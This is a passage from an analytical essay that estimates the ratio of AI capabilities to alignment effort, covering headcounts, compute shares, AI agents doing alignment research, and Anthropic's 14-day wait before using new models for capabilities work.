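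It might well have done so, since many later projects on supervising AI systems build on it. But the lost weeks could matter much more if they come at the end, when the field is larger and the systems it studies are closer to the dangerous ones. With 3,000 researchers then, 16 weeks would amount to over 900 person-years. Christiano expected most effective safety work to happen in that later period, but he also thought that slower progress now would lead to faster progress later, cancelling most of the benefit of delay.

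Another critic in the same discussion rejected the argument from numbers altogether. This critic said that Christiano's work on RLHF had made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and had done net harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Neither conclusion follows because, as Christiano replied, doing something sooner can matter a great deal even if someone else would eventually have done it, and a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits. But an earlier start also brings the harm sooner, so his reply justifies comparing *a* with *b* without showing which is larger.

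Christiano argues from the better method, because he estimated the harm and compared it with the good. The size of the harm is still uncertain by more than a factor of ten. His point about the small number of safety researchers gives a sensible starting assumption for an ordinary project, but it is weak evidence about RLHF, which was unusually influential.

### Recruiting from the capabilities side

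Aschenbrenner's hope that alignment could recruit from the much larger machine learning field gives the ratio another use. A switch from capabilities to alignment changes both sides of the ratio, so it might seem to count double. In the deadline model, adding one new person to the alignment field increases W by a fraction 1/S. Moving an average capabilities researcher across increases it by 1/S + 1/C. Dividing the second expression by the first gives

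Effect of moving one person / effect of adding one person = 1 + S/C

With 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers, moving one person from capabilities to alignment is worth only 0.3% more than adding a new alignment researcher. At a ratio of 10:1, it is worth 10% more. The more lopsided the ratio, the less it matters that the recruit has stopped working on capabilities. The extra value disappears if the recruit's old employer hires an equally good replacement.

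Larger moves follow the same pattern. If 1,000 of the 100,000 capabilities researchers joined the 300 alignment researchers, W would rise to 4.38 times its old value, compared with 4.33 times if the 1,000 came from elsewhere. If 1,000 of 10,000 frontier researchers joined an alignment field of 1,000, W would rise to 2.22 times its old value rather than 2 times, because their departure would extend the time left by 11%.

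For unusually productive researchers, leaving capabilities work can matter as much as joining alignment. Suppose a frontier researcher in a capabilities workforce of 10,000 does the work of 30 average colleagues, but would be an average member of an alignment field of 300. Joining adds 0.33% to alignment effort and leaving removes 0.3% of capabilities effort, so the move is worth nearly twice as much as adding an average newcomer to alignment. For most recruits, however, the skills they bring from machine learning probably matter more than their departure from capabilities work.

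A large pool of likely future recruits weakens the claim that one more person is unusually valuable today. In the ten-year example, 300 researchers do 3,000 person-years of work, and someone who joins at the start adds 0.33%. If another 1,000 people join halfway through, the total rises to 8,000 person-years and the early recruit's share falls to about 0.13%. The early recruit could still be worth more if the later ones need mentors or would not have joined without someone to recruit them.

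## Adding computing power and AI labour to the count

Either side can gain AI labour and computing power as well as people, but a headcount includes only the people. AI systems now do much of the work at the leading companies, and researchers need computing power to run their experiments. If one side's share of the chips and AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) is far larger than its share of the people, the headcount ratio misstates the balance of effort.

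### Why people are a shrinking part of research effort

Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that software progress in AI comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work. This requires both researchers to come up with ideas and computing power to test them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. But finding better algorithms takes experiments, and in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

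Tadepalli uses a simple model in which

Software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. Ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. The exponents behind these figures are rough. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that labour would have to become about five times as fast for AI progress to double.

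AI already supplies a large part of the labour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research employees, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

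Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research and development AI does. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models judged how much AI contributed to each kind of task. By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). People mainly supervised the work Claude led, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

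The effect on overall progress is smaller but still large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Readers can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks AI's share was below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power too. On either estimate, counting only people misses much of what changed.

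### Computing power for alignment

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning superintelligent AI and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had never kept the promise and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

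The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one. The promise could also mean either 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year.

Anthropic published more recent figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家 reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research, a ratio of other work to safety of about 16:1. When Anthropic counted only the research that AI systems did, the safety share was about 12%, or roughly 7:1.

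Anthropic considers these shares conservative because it left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing power that runs its safety filters. The company also says that safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share of the effort could be larger than its 6% share of the chips. A single week could easily be unusual, for instance if a large training run was under way.

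Under the model above, if Anthropic raised safety's share of its computing power from 6% to 12%, safety research would progress 37% faster. The same gain from labour alone would require 76% more labour. Capabilities research would lose about 6% of its computing power and slow down by only 3%. These estimates are rough because the exponents describe software progress in general, and nobody has measured them for alignment. Work that needs few experiments would gain much less.

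Outsiders may find it easier to check computing power than headcounts. Anthropic called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that companies log every computing job they run, sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Any job that improves capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.

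Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean six percentage points, the error could be as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported. Such an audit could detect a company halving its capabilities research, but it might not detect a doubling of its alignment research.

### An effective ratio

One way to include AI labour is to convert it into an equivalent number of people and add it to each side:

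Effective ratio = (capabilities staff + AI labour on capabilities) / (alignment staff + AI labour on alignment)

Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on alignment, and AI does as much work as another 100,000 people. The staff numbers are close to the 80,000 Hours figures, but the amount of AI labour is invented. The table shows how the result depends on the share of AI labour that goes to alignment.

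| Share of AI labour on alignment | Capabilities total | Alignment total | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labour at all | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10:1 |
| 5% | 105,000 | 6,000 | 17.5:1 |
| 6% | 104,000 | 7,000 | 14.9:1 |
| 12% | 98,000 | 13,000 | 7.5:1 |
| 50% | 60,000 | 51,000 | 1.2:1 |

If AI labour is split 95 to 5 in favour of capabilities, the imbalance is much worse than the headcount suggests. An even split brings the two sides close to parity. The ratio stays the same if alignment gets 1/11 of the AI labour, or about 9%, because that is alignment's share of the people. Anthropic's two figures, 6% and 12%, fall on either side of that share, so even the best available disclosure doesn't show whether AI labour is making the imbalance better or worse.

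The effective ratio depends more on how AI labour is split between capabilities and alignment than on how much of it there is. If AI only quadrupled everyone's output, as Anthropic's employees estimated, it would add the equivalent of 33,000 people to the 11,000. Splitting that labour 95 to 5 gives a ratio of 15.6:1, not far below the 17.5:1 for three times as much AI labour. With this split, no amount of AI labour can raise the ratio above 19:1. If AI instead made every researcher four times as productive, the ratio would stay at 10:1.

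The split is hard to measure. A company can record its agents' running hours and costs, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth a day of a person's work on one task and nothing on another. The formula also assumes that AI labour is as useful for alignment as for capabilities. If it were only half as useful for alignment, the 17.5:1 in the table would become 30:1. If it were useless for the hardest alignment problems, the ratio for those problems would be 105:1.

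### AI agents as alignment researchers

An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 suggests that AI labour can be very useful for some alignment research. Agents running Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a version of the supervision problem that Aschenbrenner considered the core difficulty. The scoring scale ran from how well the weak supervisor did by itself to how well the strong model did after training on correct answers.

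Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed roughly 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other, closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. At the $500,000 a year assumed earlier for a safety researcher, two people would cost about $19,000 for a week. The agents therefore achieved about four times as much for a similar sum, though they worked around ten times as many hours.

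People still chose the problem for the agents and wrote the scoring rules, and *When AI builds itself* describes setting the direction as the only meaningful role a human played. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a serious limitation because alignment researchers mainly want methods that keep working as models become more capable.

Capabilities research offers many more problems with a ready-made score than alignment research does. For example, Anthropic regularly measures how much faster its models can make a small training program run. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. There is no comparable score for whether a model would deceive its supervisors in a situation nobody has tested.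 AI agents may therefore speed up capabilities work more than alignment work, even if a company divides them equally between the two.

Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that its judgment about which goals to choose still has large gaps. For now, people at the company are better than Claude at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

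Poor judgment could do a lot of damage in alignment research. An agent that stopped at the first method that seemed to work might miss cases where the method fails, and one that trusted the wrong results would judge poorly whether an alignment method is safe to rely on.

The models' judgment is improving, however. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models what they would have done. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. Selecting only poor choices by researchers favours the models, but it doesn't explain the rise.

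### The 14-day wait

Companies can also decide which work their newest model does first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of future models. According to the passage that Reece (2026) quotes in *Today's AI safety posts*, the wait is meant to stop a new model from immediately helping to build the next one and to give people more time to study the new one.

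The rule applies only to capabilities research, so Anthropic can use the new model for alignment straight away. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days and normally puts 95% of the newest model's labour into capabilities research and the rest into alignment. If the company barred the capabilities work for 14 days and changed nothing else, the ratio of capabilities to alignment labour from that model would fall from 19:1 to 16:1. If alignment researchers got all of the model's labour for those two weeks, the ratio would be about 4:1. But the rule does not require this, and Anthropic could use the same chips to run an older model on capabilities research.

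*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes a stricter rule, under which a company could use a new model only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. This would reduce the danger of trusting an untested model, but would also delay its use in other alignment research.

The delay to capabilities is probably modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that keeping the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for legislation would postpone them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Two to four extra weeks would give 1,000 alignment researchers another 38 to 77 person-years of work.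 If AI labour equivalent to another 5,000 people works alongside them, the total gain is 230 to 460 person-years.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He supposes that AI will need six more generations of Claude once it starts improving itself. Six waits would total 84 days, a short time to solve problems that have occupied alignment researchers for years. The wait is more useful as practice for a longer one.

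### The value of one more human researcher

If AI labour simply replaces human labour, one more person matters less. With 1,000 people and AI labour equivalent to another 5,000 working on alignment, a newcomer who works without AI increases the effort by 0.017% instead of 0.1%. Under logarithmic returns, the newcomer is worth a sixth as much. Splitting AI labour evenly between alignment and capabilities would make the effective ratio look best, but it would also bring the alignment total to 51,000 and reduce the newcomer's value to about a fiftieth of what it would be without AI labour.

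But the newcomer will probably use AI too. If each of the 1,000 researchers directs AI labour worth five people, and the newcomer can do the same, the increase is six in 6,000, which is 0.1% again. The newcomer can do the same only if there is enough computing power to run the extra agents. If the alignment side already uses all the computing power it has, the newcomer's agents will leave less for other researchers. In that case, a company could do more for alignment by giving its existing researchers extra chips than by hiring.

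People become more valuable if human judgment is the bottleneck. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if Claude produces code faster than people can check it, and the same could happen in alignment research. In the April experiment, one problem and one set of scoring rules gave the agents 800 hours of work, the equivalent of 20 working weeks. Someone who can pose ten more such problems, or spot a result that only looks good, could add far more than one person's work.

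Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up safety research. If he is right, people will still have hard problems to work on after agents take over the routine experiments, which is another reason to value people with good judgment.

Timing could still reduce a newcomer's value. In six months, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26%. The organisations Teichman interviewed had expected demand for junior technical staff to fall in two to five years, but at that pace it could fall sooner.
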